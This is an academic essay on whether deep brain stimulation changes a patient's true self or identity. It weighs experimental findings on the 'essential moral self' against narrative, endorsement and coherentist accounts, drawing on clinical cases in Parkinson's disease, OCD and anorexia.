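*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments with American volunteers on which parts of a mind people regard as essential to someone's identity. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash, and rated whether he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when he thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 was the neutral point, only the loss of conscience led people on average to deny that he was Jim, and only slightly.

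In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 to 100 percent. In a third, 79 people imagined seeing a friend again after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self.

| Kind of change | Pill (average, %) | Old friend (average, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7 | 62.3 |
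| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | Not a category | 38.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

People also put moral traits first when they judged what a soul would carry into a new body and what would survive reincarnation. In the reincarnation experiment, 118 people chose between pairs of traits. They picked honesty 89 percent of the time and creativity, the most popular non-moral trait, 46.6 percent of the time. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication of this work.

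The averages hide some overlap. In the pill experiment, removing traumatic memories scored 65.5, higher than most of the moral traits. Religious piety scored 52.1, the lowest of the moral items and slightly below cherished memories of time with one's parents. Piety's low score fits poorly with Witt and colleagues' choice of lost faith as the model of a core change, although a person can lose piety without losing belief, and becoming "spiritual" scored 64 in the old-friend experiment.

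These results support the idea that some parts of a mind matter more to identity than others, but they give less support to the idea that the important parts are the ones that most others depend on. Strohminger and Nichols included attention, planning and learning ability because these affect nearly everything a person does, and people rated them well below moral traits. Witt and colleagues could answer that they mean a different kind of dependence, since poor attention may hamper all of Ruth's projects without removing her reasons for any of them.

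Strohminger and Nichols (2015) later moved from imaginary pills to real illness. They recruited 248 people, mostly wives, through online support groups for relatives of patients with three diseases. Seventy-six had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, 114 with Alzheimer's disease, and 58 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The relatives rated the patient's symptoms, how much each of 64 traits had changed (the analysis used the 15 most and the 15 least related to morality), and whether the patient still seemed the same person. On a five-point scale of whether the patient was "still the same person underneath", the averages were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, though the relatives reported similar damage to daily functioning in all three.

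Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed when they held the others constant. Relatives who reported one standard deviation more moral change also reported about 0.73 of a standard deviation more change in identity (a standardized coefficient of 0.73). Language loss had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had almost none (−0.03). Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28. That was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 patients gives only weak evidence that memory makes no difference.

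A bigger worry is that the same relative supplied both ratings. A wife who already feels that she is living with a stranger may judge her husband less honest and less kind because of it. Strohminger and Nichols tested whether a deteriorating relationship might explain the loss of perceived identity, and that model fared worse than one in which the loss of perceived identity explains the deterioration. But they surveyed each relative only once, so they could not tell which change came first.

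### Continuity or approval

People who make these judgments may partly be reporting what they like. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found in 2014 that people see morally good changes in others as closer to the true self than morally bad ones. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the work with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. When participants had to choose between answers, the effect was smaller than in the original, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variation in the answers that the effect explains) of 0.20 against 0.39. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) report in a review that people across cultures see the true self as good, whether they are judging themselves or others. What people count as good varies with their own moral beliefs.

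This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge what has survived by a relative's testimony. When Adrian's wife says he is not the man she married, she may have noticed that something central is gone, or she may simply find him embarrassing. Likewise, a doctor who thinks a calmer patient has been "restored" could be mistaking a welcome change for the return of something central.

Defenders can reply, fairly convincingly, that improvements also seem to threaten identity, which we would not expect if people were merely expressing disapproval. In the pill experiment, participants judged that removing psychopathy would change a person more than removing any other trait, at 73.6 percent. *Investigating the Moral Self* summarizes later work by Prinz and Nichols in which moral changes, whether for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

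The reply works for judgments about how much a person has changed, but not for judgments about whether the change brought out his true self. Friends of a miser who becomes generous may think he has changed greatly and is also more truly himself. Both improvements and declines affect how much people think he has changed, while approval affects whether they think the change brought out his true self. The dispute about DBS is often about the true self, so the evidence supporting the reply does not help much there. Relatives' judgments also do not show how patients see themselves. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that moral changes may have a weaker effect when people judge their own identity.

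### When the core itself changes

Keeping one's core values does not make every new want one's own. Participant 17's heightened sexual desire apparently left her other priorities intact, yet she felt that it belonged to someone standing next to her. A defender of the core-values view can still count her case as a success, because her intact values gave her a basis for rejecting the desire and asking for a different setting. On this reading, doctors can trust a patient's judgment about her new wants if her core values are preserved, and it is up to her to say which of those wants are hers.

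Patients whose core values came from an illness are a harder case for the core-values test. A woman with anorexia may organize her meals, friendships and ambitions around being thin. If treatment works, she loses that core value, so her recovery counts as a loss of identity under the test. One answer is to compare her with the person she was before she fell ill. That would suit the accountant, who had a healthy adult life to return to, but not Adrian or the journalist, who was ill from the age of eight. Another is to accept that her identity has changed but deny that this alone decides whether treatment was worthwhile. In the usual ethical argument, as Witt and colleagues describe it, a change of identity is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of treatment, and a recovering patient might think it a minor one.

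De Haan and colleagues raise a deeper objection: a change in core attitudes can itself be authentic or inauthentic. They point to Witt and colleagues' own example of a believer who finds out for himself that there is no God. Another believer might lose her faith on the afternoon a clinician raises the voltage of her brain stimulator. Both start with the same beliefs and end with the same beliefs, so the core-periphery model counts them as equally changed. Yet his unbelief seems to be his own, while hers is at least open to question.

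Witt and colleagues separate the question of when identity has changed from the ethics of that change, which protects their model from the objection. It also means that the model can't be used to decide whether the woman's unbelief is her own. The man can give his reasons for losing his faith, but she may be able to cite only the stimulation voltage.

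## Keeping one life story

On the narrative view, even a large change preserves identity if the person can make it part of one continuing and truthful story of their life. The man who reasoned his way out of his faith can call his unbelief his own because his doubts are part of that story.

### Living a life as a story

In niin & näin's interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman explains that a person's life story is mostly implicit, and that people don't go about narrating their lives. When she writes her answers to the interviewer, part of what writing is like for her is being a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, doing something that has a point and may have consequences. People put parts of the story into words when they need to make themselves intelligible to others.

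In a life story, some events matter more than others, and how much an event matters depends on the rest of the story. If someone stops for coffee on the way to work and meets her future life partner, a trivial decision turns out to have been a turning point. On Parfit's count, it would be one connection among thousands. Ruth's grief for her sister was peripheral under the load-bearing model, but her sister's death might be the most important event in her life story.

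The narrative view also allows more change. Schechtman denies that identity consists in keeping certain key traits, and thinks even radical change is compatible with one continuing story. A woman who recovers from anorexia loses a core value, but she may be able to say how she fell ill, why she came to want help and what she has cared about since.

Patients whose life stories break down are still persons. Since 2014, Schechtman has distinguished the "moral self", who understands herself as continuing over time and can answer for what she does, from the "basic person", who needs no life story. Babies and people with advanced dementia are basic persons. Moral selfhood comes in degrees, so a patient can lose only part of it after surgery.

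### Why stimulation strains the story

For Schechtman, a life story must meet two constraints to make someone who she is. The articulation constraint requires her to be able to explain why she acts, believes and feels as she does. She need not recount her whole life, but she should be able to account for parts of it when asked. The reality constraint requires her story to fit the basic facts. It may contain small mistakes, but the story of someone alive today cannot include fighting at Waterloo.

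Schechtman imagines a Mr. Garrison, 61, who agrees to DBS for the tremors and severe apathy of Parkinson's disease. Before the operation he was shy, a loyal Republican and keen on his work. Afterwards he is gregarious, supports the Democrats and has given up his job to promote social, political and charitable causes.

If his daughter asks why he left his job, he can say that charity matters more to him than work. If she asks why it matters more now, he can't point to anything in his earlier plans or beliefs that led him there. He can say that the current did it, which explains the change but gives no reason to prefer charity to work, so he fails the articulation constraint. He could say instead that he had thought hard about society and changed his mind. That would give a reason, but it would be false, so he would fail the reality constraint. Goddard, in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the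 “Lens of Agency”*, reports that Schechtman finds such cases somewhat like brainwashing. *Memory-Modulation* restates her concern as whether someone changed because of what she saw, learned or thought, or through a direct effect on her brain.

The difficulty is greater when the change is rapid. Schechtman drew on press reports of early trials for depression in which patients' moods changed quickly, sometimes during the operation (Bluhm, Cabrera and McKenzie, 2020, *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*). A woman who becomes less gloomy over two years can explain the change by drawing on the events of those years, but if her mood lifts on the operating table, she has only the operation to explain it. In a passage quoted by de Haan and colleagues, Schechtman remarks that such a change is hard to see as "in any way a product of the patient's own will or effort".

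A life story can also lose its continuity without the person acquiring strange new values. Goddard explains that this can happen when treatment removes the illness around which patients had organized their understanding of themselves, as it may have for the journalist. Bluhm and colleagues point out that the team who interviewed her and the other Parkinson's patients stressed social and personal difficulties that the electrode probably did not cause directly, although the team did not rule out a direct effect. So for many patients, the explanation that "the current did it" may be false. Mr. Garrison's case is one of the rarer ones in which stimulation itself changes what someone cares about.

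### Repairing the story

Schechtman thinks patients can often repair the damage. After a sudden change, a patient can take a longer view, in which she was ill, considered her options and chose an operation. The moment when someone switched on the current then becomes a short episode in a story she was directing. For slower changes, Schechtman suggests that patients and their relatives prepare a story before surgery about how life will go on afterwards, so that they can later see the changes as a continuation. While the accountant was still working half-time, he and his wife might have discussed who would manage the money if he recovered. But a prepared story can fail, as the journalist's hopes for her projects did.

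Goddard objects that if Mr. Garrison breaks the articulation constraint when he mentions the stimulator and the reality constraint when he leaves it out, it is hard to see how the proposed remedy of retelling his story could help him. She prefers a looser version of the view, which the philosophers Mackenzie and Poltera developed for schizophrenia. It allows a person to include an illness in her story without endorsing what it made her think. A DBS patient could likewise say that for some months the stimulator made her want to gamble, and that she never wanted to be like that.

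This sounds like what a sensible patient would say, but it conflicts with Schechtman's original account, on which a trait or desire becomes a person's own because it has a place in her story. If she can give the urge to gamble a place in her story and still disown it, then a desire must become hers through something other than its place in the story.

### Consent, and other people's versions

The philosopher Françoise Baylis accepts much of Schechtman's picture but thinks Mr. Garrison can easily keep one life story by including his consent in it. He had tremors and apathy, agreed to an operation on his brain, and has cared about different things since. This story is true, and a stranger could follow it. Baylis also suspects that the unease depends on the example. If a severely depressed patient became happy after the same kind of operation, few people would think her identity was in danger,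 even though her happiness also came from an electrode.

Her reply works best when the patient chose the operation to bring about the change. A woman who asks surgeons to relieve her compulsive fears, and is then less afraid, has a reason for the change as well as a cause. Mr. Garrison wanted steadier hands and more energy. His consent explains why he has an electrode in his brain, and perhaps why he is livelier, but it doesn't explain why he supports the Democrats, any more than it would explain a new passion for stamp collecting.

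Baylis's own account, which she calls relational identity, gives other people a larger role. Schechtman already held that a person's story must bear the right relation to other people's concepts of who she is. Baylis makes this a continuing negotiation in which a person projects a story about herself, others accept or resist it, and her identity is whatever balance they reach. Baylis's "equilibrium constraint" requires others to accept the story at least minimally, though they may be wrong and the balance may not last.

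Her example is Richard, an actor whose testimonial she found on a manufacturer's website. Stimulation cured his stiffness but slurred his speech, so he took up writing. Suppose he thinks he was a brilliant actor whose career was cut short by illness, while his friends think he was an average actor who has finally found his talent. He can accept their view, look for friends who share his own, or decide that they are mistaken.

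Baylis also reads Dubiel's memoir in this way. Dubiel considered his faint, slurred speech the worst effect of the operation, and she thinks it was so bad because of how it affected him around other people. Once he had learned to adjust the current to the occasion, he recovered some of his authority as a professor and could again imagine a place for himself at the university. When she met him in 2009, she suggested that a control near the wrist would be more discreet. He rejected the idea because it would make him feel like a machine.

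The relational account describes a marriage like Adrian's well. His wife will not accept his story about himself, so they have no settled answer about who he is. The account is less useful for deciding who is right. The accountant's wife preferred him docile, but it would be strange if her refusal to accept any other version of him made him docile again in any important sense. Baylis agrees that people can force a story on someone, which she calls oppression. She thinks prejudice against disabled people threatens patients' identities more than electrodes do. She considers the general worry about DBS and identity trivial, since any major life event would pose the same threat. She makes an exception for stimulation that undermines a patient's ability to make choices at all, as it may in compulsive gambling.

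### When reasons turn into causes

In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) accepts Baylis's point that a marriage or a bereavement can disrupt a life story as badly as brain stimulation can. But she argues that direct interventions in the brain can also take away the meaning of what a person feels, believes or does. She uses "meaning" for the personal value an event has for someone in light of her history and hopes. Winning a tennis tournament means a great deal to a woman who has trained for it all her life, and a list of the muscles she used would not explain why.

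People can explain what they do by beliefs and intentions, by biochemistry, or, as they often do, by a mix of the two. A man who knows that he gets angry when he is hungry eats lunch instead of wondering what his wife has done to annoy him. Leuenberger points out that his story still makes sense under this explanation, but his anger is no longer about anything. If she is right, "the current did it" need not make Mr. Garrison's story incoherent, but it gives no significance to his new concern for charity.

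Dubiel had been severely depressed for a year when his doctors made a small change in the voltage and reversed the polarity of his electrodes. The depression lifted within a second, and friends he telephoned thought he had fallen in love. He was glad but also somewhat humiliated. For a year he had felt the weight of the world in the sad stories going through his head, and wiping them away at the push of a button seemed "almost frivolous". The adjustment also changed his view of the past, because his depression had seemed a response to real sorrows and now looked like a fault in his brain.

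For Leuenberger, the difference is whether the influence helps explain the particular values that result. If someone changes her values after reading a book, its contents help explain why she adopted these values and not others. Parkinson's disease led the actor Michael J. Fox to start a research foundation and write books, and his situation and character make that response understandable. An electrode acts on neurons regardless of what the patient has lived through, and its voltage doesn't explain why a man would come to prefer charity to work.

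She thinks DBS encourages the biochemical view more than other treatments do. It can act almost instantly, a wire in the brain is easy to understand as a cause, and the patient always carries the device, although most patients seem not to notice it much. The antidepressant Prozac takes three or four weeks to work, so patients can think they have come to see things differently, and they choose to take it every day. Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, works within an hour, but a student can take it for a particular exam and so connect its effects with her own purposes. Psychedelic drugs produce an experience that a person can cite as the source of an insight. In psychotherapy, patient and therapist talk about reasons and feelings.

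This ranking rests on philosophical argument and a few individual cases, and Leuenberger asks for more research on how patients tell their stories. The ranking may also favor a story that is less true. If Prozac acts on a patient's mood as directly as a stimulator does, the weeks before it takes effect may only make it easier for her to credit herself with an insight that the drug produced. Her story would then be more meaningful than Dubiel's but less accurate.

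Choosing treatment can restore some meaning. Someone who has fought depression all her life and then chooses DBS can see her relief as the result of that choice, even though the electrical process has no meaning in itself. With time, a new trait may also become part of new friendships and plans, and she may stop thinking of it as an effect of the stimulation. Leuenberger therefore partly supports Baylis's reply about consent. Consent makes the treatment part of the patient's plans, but her new concerns may become part of her life story only later.

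Treatment can also add meaning when the patient sees her illness as the alien force. De Haan and colleagues interviewed one woman who said that she used to be "Lea with the compulsions", with the compulsions in charge and Lea behind them. After DBS she still had compulsions, but Lea was in the foreground. The biochemical explanation applied to the years before surgery for her, and perhaps for others among the 13 patients who felt more themselves after treatment.

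### Too many stories

De Haan and colleagues find the narrative view too easy to satisfy, because many stories, including contradictory ones, can fit the basic facts about a life. "This is a side effect" and "this is who I really am" may both be intelligible accounts of the same new boldness, and the two constraints do not seem to favor either. Schechtman wrote that what matters is whether patients and those close to them can see a change as expressing the patient's self. De Haan and colleagues reply that a patient would want the change to actually express her self. A convincing story will not satisfy someone who is anxious not to deceive herself.

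They also object that Schechtman treats the changes as problems of adjustment, which a patient can reduce by revising her story. Sometimes the doctors should change the stimulation settings instead. Participant 17's therapist could have helped her fit her heightened sexual desire into her idea of herself, but it was much better to change the stimulation.

In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman concedes that her critics would have a point if the narrative view implied that a story became true simply because someone told it about herself, but she does not think it does. A story also has to make sense to other people if they are to hold its teller accountable. She told niin & näin that her view contains an element of constructivism, but "a very small one".

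A narrative theorist can add that a life story must fit the facts, including what caused a change. Participant 17's desire subsided when the settings changed. If she had been telling herself that she had merely discovered a passionate side to her nature, she would have had to take this into account. She also doesn't have to accept every change as part of who she is. Her life story can include the episode "I had a side effect, I told my therapist and we found a better setting", which presents her as someone who knew her own mind.

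But a change of settings shows only that a desire depends on the current, and that dependence does not make it alien. Other patients with the same side effect welcomed it as the return of their normal sexuality. The theorist can reasonably say that both verdicts may be right, because a desire that returns after years of illness has a different place in a life from a new one. But applying this answer requires knowing what the person was like when well, and nobody knows that about Adrian. Schechtman allows that people may assess the facts of a life differently. Adrian and his wife do, and since both can give a truthful account of him, the narrative view gives no reason to prefer his account to hers.

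## Endorsement and coherence with earlier values

One way to settle the disagreement between Adrian and his wife is to let Adrian decide. He has thought about his new openness and is glad of it. On the endorsement view, a desire or trait is a person's own if she approves of it on reflection, whether or not it was part of her past.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire, such as wanting not to want the drug. Frankfurt compared two addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict wishes he did not have it, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he rejects. The willing addict approves of his craving, or "identifies" with it, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he wants to have.

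People can also have conflicting attitudes toward their own desires. A man might like his craving because it makes him good company, but also want to be someone who doesn't need it. Frankfurt therefore came to require wholeheartedness, meaning that the person's higher-order attitudes do not conflict.

Participant 17, who disowned her increased sexual desire, resembles the unwilling addict, while Adrian resembles the willing one. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, apply Frankfurt's model to depression. A depressed woman may wholeheartedly want to get out of bed, go to work and see her friends. Her second-order desires are intact, but she cannot act on them. If stimulation lifts her depression, it helps her live as she already wanted to, so Beeker and colleagues expect DBS to increase the autonomy of depressed patients more often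 than it reduces it.

The model is harder to apply to patients who behaved strangely during stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Beeker and colleagues discuss a man of 72 who bought a new car although he had been disabled for years and would never be able to drive it. A man of 45 broke into a parked car in a crowded street. Another patient began to write religious poems, though he had never shown any interest in religion. Case reports rarely include second-order desires, so nobody can tell whether the poet was following a manic whim or a wish he had long suppressed. Beeker and colleagues infer that at least some of these patients acted against their own higher-order desires, since hardly anyone wants to waste money or face criminal charges. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on what people in general want, while Frankfurt's test depends on what the particular patient wants. The break-in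 is better evidence, because the man could not explain why he did it.

### Creating oneself

The philosopher David DeGrazia uses endorsement to explain how people can change themselves and still be true to themselves. He argued in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that the self is not merely something waiting to be discovered, and that people partly decide who to become. As Pugh and colleagues present his account, a project of self-creation is authentic if it is both honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

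- The person chooses the project because she prefers it.
- She has this preference because she identifies with it and prefers to have it, or would do so if she considered the matter.
- Her identification does not result mainly from influences that she would find alienating if she reflected carefully.

Suppose a shy salesman takes a drug to become bolder. He wants to be bold and approves of wanting this, but he formed the preference while his colleagues were mocking quiet people. His project of becoming bolder is autonomous if, on careful reflection, he would accept that they had a point, but not if he would resent their influence.

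This account allows for very large changes. Critics of mood-altering drugs sometimes argue that the drugs are highly problematic because they alter a person's identity. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, replies that this argument uses "identity" in two senses. A drug may well alter someone's narrative identity, but we can safely assume that altering identity is bad only if it means numerical identity, since losing that would mean ceasing to exist. If the critics mean narrative identity throughout, they still have to explain what is wrong with changing it when the person autonomously consents.

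### The self here and now

The narrative view can seem to tie patients to their illnesses. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill consider a woman who has had severe OCD for many years. Keeping her obsessions might fit her life story better than losing them, but she may think that breaking with that story would serve her real self better. They conclude that the true self is a "synchronic" notion, meaning that one can ask how fully a person expresses it at a given moment without considering her history. A radical change may even express it more fully. This view suits Adrian, whose history is mostly one of illness.

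Nyholm and O'Neill (2017) reply to Pugh and colleagues in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value: Further Reflections*. They explain that they were describing a concept patients and families use, and were not claiming that a true self exists independently of it. They also think patients may benefit from believing they have some say in who they are. They borrow Sartre's term "bad faith" for the self-deception of someone who thinks she has a fixed essence and can do nothing about it.

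But a person's present approval may not cover everything that is now their own. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologizing when she isn't wrong. She still sees tense situations as calling for an apology, and sometimes she gives one. Her resolution has already changed her, since she would now be disappointed in herself for apologizing. But White argues that her apology is not a mere movement, like a muscle spasm, because it comes from a way of life she has not fully left behind.

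Samantha and Participant 17 both reject what motivates them. But Samantha's habit seems to be her own in a way that Participant 17's heightened desire was not, probably because Samantha lived by her habit for years. A test based only on what each woman approves of now would treat the two cases alike.

### The regress objection

In *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity*, Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope (2014) raise a more general problem for endorsement. They draw on personal accounts and empirical studies, mostly of people with bipolar disorder or anorexia, and find that many of these people are preoccupied with which parts of themselves are authentic. A woman with bipolar disorder might want to write an opera only when her mood is high, and wonder whether the ambition is really hers. An endorsement theorist would tell her that the ambition is hers if she approves of it after careful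 reflection. This is little help, because she wanted to know whether it was hers so that she could decide whether to approve of it. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, Erler and Hope write that the question of authenticity "precedes and informs" such decisions.

Relying on the woman's approval also leads to a regress. When she reflects on her ambition, she has to use some value, perhaps that a bold life is better than a safe one. But she may hold this value more strongly when her mood is high, so to know whether her approval counts, she would need to know whether the value behind it is her own. If she checks that value by asking whether she approves of it, she relies on a further value that raises the same doubt, so wherever she stops, she is trusting a value she has not checked.

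DeGrazia's condition about alienating influences does not end the regress, since a patient has to use her present values to judge which influences are alienating. Requiring wholeheartedness may make the problem worse. If a stimulator changed only some of her values, the others might conflict with them and alert her that something was wrong. If it changed all of them in the same direction, no conflict would remain, so a more thorough change would be easier for her to approve of wholeheartedly. Pugh and colleagues think the objection is especially serious for a purely synchronic view, on which a person can check her present values only against those same values.

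Agnes Callard raises another objection to endorsement in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018). She argues that people can endorse only what they already value, so endorsement cannot give them new values. Suppose a woman values her appearance, her independence and equality between the sexes. If she asks whether her appearance is worth caring about, she already assumes that it is and cannot judge impartially. She could instead ask whether someone who valued only independence and equality should also care about appearance. Even if the answer is no, it doesn't tell her what she should value, because she is not that person.

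She could also consider all three values together and conclude that her concern for her appearance fits badly with the other two. Callard accepts that people can reach such conclusions, but points out that the woman would still care about her appearance just as much and would have learned only that she is not as she ought to be.

Callard's argument makes Adrian's approval less decisive than it seems, because we also need to know what he valued before the operation. If he already valued openness but was too anxious to practice it, his approval matters because it expresses a value he held before the stimulation. But if the stimulation gave him both his openness and his high opinion of it, his approval is little evidence that either is his own.

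### Values that support one another

Pugh and colleagues keep reflective endorsement but try to stop the regress. They compare the problem to one in the theory of knowledge. Foundationalists hold that beliefs rest on basic beliefs that need no further support, while coherentists hold that beliefs can justify one another as parts of a system. An essentialist about the self resembles a foundationalist, because she needs a basic self to check everything else against. Pugh and colleagues prefer a coherentist account of the self, based on the philosopher Laura Ekstrom's account of autonomy.

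On this account, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she holds that cohere, which roughly means that they are compatible with one another. When two desires conflict, she decides which is more worth satisfying in light of her other values and beliefs. Suppose Ruth, the invented bus driver who saves for her brother's children, also wants a motorcycle and cannot afford both. If she judges that saving matters more, given everything else she cares about, her preference for saving can become part of her true self. Her wish for the motorcycle may remain strong, but that does not make it part of her true self.

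Ekstrom gives three reasons for identifying the self with attitudes that cohere. Such attitudes tend to last because reasons support them; the person can defend them when challenged; and she feels comfortable owning them. Her attitudes can cohere in this way without her approving of her past. Pugh and colleagues note that a successful academic may value his obsessive attention to detail, while a compulsive hand-washer may desperately want to be rid of her compulsion. Pugh and colleagues can therefore agree with Nyholm and O'Neill that a patient has no duty to stay true to a history of illness.

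They reply to the regress objection that the approval must also belong to a coherent character, and that one must be able to trace how that character developed through changes that made sense to the person. The woman who wants to write an opera can therefore ask whether her ambition fits what she has cared about over the years, including when her mood was ordinary. She has some evidence that the ambition is hers if she has always loved singing and regretted giving up composition, but reason for doubt if nothing outside her high moods supports it.

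### Scrooge and the raft

Pugh and colleagues illustrate radical change with Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous after ghosts visit him overnight. An essentialist can say that Scrooge was never a miser at heart and that the ghosts helped him discover this. Pugh and colleagues also offer a reading in which he really was a miser and the ghosts gave him reasons to change. They showed him that he would die alone and despised if he went on as he was. This could persuade him only because he already thought such a death would be bad. He gave up one value because of another he held before, during and after the change.

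They compare this to rebuilding a raft at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank, but they need other planks to stand on while they do it. A person can likewise replace any of her values, as long as a value she keeps throughout the change gives her a reason to make it. In time she may replace them all. Suppose a young man starts out valuing wealth, his neighbors' respect and his father's approval, and then changes as follows.

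| Value he gives up | Value he adopts | Why the change makes sense to him |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Generosity | He wants his neighbors' respect, and they despise rich men who give nothing |
| His neighbors' respect | Fairness | He has become generous, and his neighbors sneer at the people he helps |
| His father's approval | Honesty | He cares about fairness, and his father cheats his tenants |

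He ends up with none of the three values he started with, yet he had a reason for each step. Suppose a second man started with the same three values and a stimulator replaced them overnight with the ones the first man reached. He might approve of his new values just as warmly, but nothing he had cared about throughout would explain why he adopted them. On Pugh and colleagues' account, only the first man's change is authentic. On the core-values view, the two changes count the same, as did those of the two believers who lost their faith.

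A dilemma in Callard's chapter, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, shows a weak point in the raft. If a new value follows from values the person already has, he is only working out what he was already committed to. If it does not follow from them, it is hard to see how acquiring it could be his own doing. At the first step in the table, the young man's wish for respect gives him a reason to give money away, but a man who gives only to impress his neighbors does not yet value generosity. Scrooge's fear of dying alone was likewise a reason to treat people better, but a calculating miser could have acted on it and stayed just as miserly.

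Pugh and colleagues could reply that they require a change to be intelligible, and that a value can help make sense of a change without logically implying it. People often start doing something for one reason and come to care about it for its own sake. This seems right, but it makes the test less strict. An observer can understand why giving might lead to generosity, even though the young man's original reason doesn't account for the whole change. The looser the standard of intelligibility, the easier it is to find some earlier value that makes sense of whatever the stimulator produced.

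Nyholm and O'Neill doubt that the history is needed. A person can find out which of two desires fits better with the rest of her values by looking at the values she has now, because whether they are old or new makes no difference to whether they cohere. Nyholm and O'Neill also suspect that people who find guidance in the idea of a true self usually have something more substantial than coherence in mind, such as a value they truly want to live by.

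Nyholm and O'Neill seem to be right about guidance, since Ruth could choose between saving and the motorcycle without any record of her past. But history matters when something may have changed all of a person's values at once. The man who reasoned his way to generosity and the man whose stimulator gave it to him have equally coherent values now, so a test of present coherence cannot distinguish them. Nyholm and O'Neill could accept this and say the two men are equally authentic, but many people will find it hard to believe that the cause of the change makes no difference.

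### Unwanted urges and lost concern

Pugh and colleagues use their account to distinguish side effects that a patient can judge from those that undermine her judgment. They describe a 70-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus. He insisted that his partner satisfy him. Afterwards he was "back to his normal self" and had to face being unable to control urges he did not want. Pugh and colleagues call the urges an inauthentic trait. They assume that he had not valued such behavior before the operation, and the case report suggests that he still did not.

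Because the patient's values were intact, Pugh and colleagues don't treat the urges as a decisive reason to stop stimulation, and they largely leave it to him to weigh the benefits and harms. But some of the harm fell on his partner, and his assessment of his interests might not give enough weight to hers.

Their contrasting example is a patient whom stimulation has made apathetic. Clinicians can measure apathy with a scale that covers loss of interest in things that used to be important to the patient and difficulty starting activities. Suppose she says she wants to continue the treatment, but only because she no longer cares about its wider effects, including the apathy itself. Because the stimulation has affected the grounds on which she decides, Pugh and colleagues argue that doctors should give her preference much less weight, especially if she says something different with the stimulator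 off.

Their conclusion holds even if she has kept her values and lost only the drive to act on them, which their definition of valuing allows. If her values no longer motivate her, her request to continue does not express them, so it is weak evidence of what she values.

Hypersexuality can fall on either side of the distinction. A patient might become hypersexual, see nothing abnormal about it and approve, and Pugh and colleagues think that such approval may also be inauthentic. But some of the patients with OCD welcomed the same side effect as a return to their normal sexuality. On the coherence account, a doctor can ask what each patient valued before the operation and, if possible, before the illness. If a man had long regretted losing his sex life, that older value supports his approval, whereas someone who had lived happily without one may have only his current feelings to support it.

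### Anorexia and the divided patient

Anorexia is a harder test because the illness can affect what a person values before any treatment begins. Some of the people Erler and Hope discuss regard the healthy self as the real one, while others regard the disorder as part of who they are. Some think the effects of medication are inauthentic. Others feel they have two equally authentic selves, or that authenticity doesn't matter and the only question is which life would be better.

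One way to resolve these disagreements is to judge values by their content. Jacinta Tan and colleagues call the extreme value that some patients place on low weight a "pathological value" and deny that it is authentic. This gives clear guidance, but Pugh and colleagues object that it gives healthcare providers, rather than the patient, authority over what is authentically hers. They do not simply take the patient's word either, since people with anorexia may often change their minds about which values are their own. They would examine why she wants to be thin, what else she values, whether her reasons have any basis in reality, and how long these attitudes have fitted together.

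They accept that this inquiry could conclude that her wish to be thin is authentic, particularly if she has been ill for many years and has built a coherent character around it. This is uncomfortable because the longer an illness goes untreated, the more time the patient has to organize her life around it. Someone who has given up her friends, her studies and her interest in food may have few values left that conflict with thinness. If coherence requires only that her values are compatible, a life narrowed by illness may be more coherent than the conflicted life of a woman in recovery. Pugh and colleagues also ask for rational beliefs, which rules out cases such as a patient who believes she is fat when she is starving, but not a patient who knows exactly how thin she is and thinks thinness is worth the danger.

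The account gives even less guidance when a patient alternates between two coherent sets of values. In one state of mind she wants help, and in the other she values extreme thinness above her safety. She has to decide which state to treat as more truly hers, but any value she uses to decide belongs to one of the two sets. Pugh and colleagues concede that they have no easy answer, which they consider fitting for such a hard case. Other people can at least point out to her how strong certain reasons are and what is at stake.

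The patient could become more coherent by staying in either state of mind, so coherence doesn't favor the healthy one. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest favoring the state in which her values are "tolerable", meaning that even people who don't share them regard them as sensible or legitimate. They argue that shared values hold relationships together. The patient and her family become alienated from each other when she regards anyone she perceives as fat as unworthy, but they can live together on the basis of shared values when she steps back from that idea. For the sake of their relationship, she and her family therefore have reason to treat the state in which she steps back as closer to her true self.

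They limit this proposal mainly to patients who have no stable values to consult, other things being equal. It need not determine treatment, because autonomy and medical benefit also matter. They also warn families not to dictate how the patient should live by the shared values, since that can itself be alienating.

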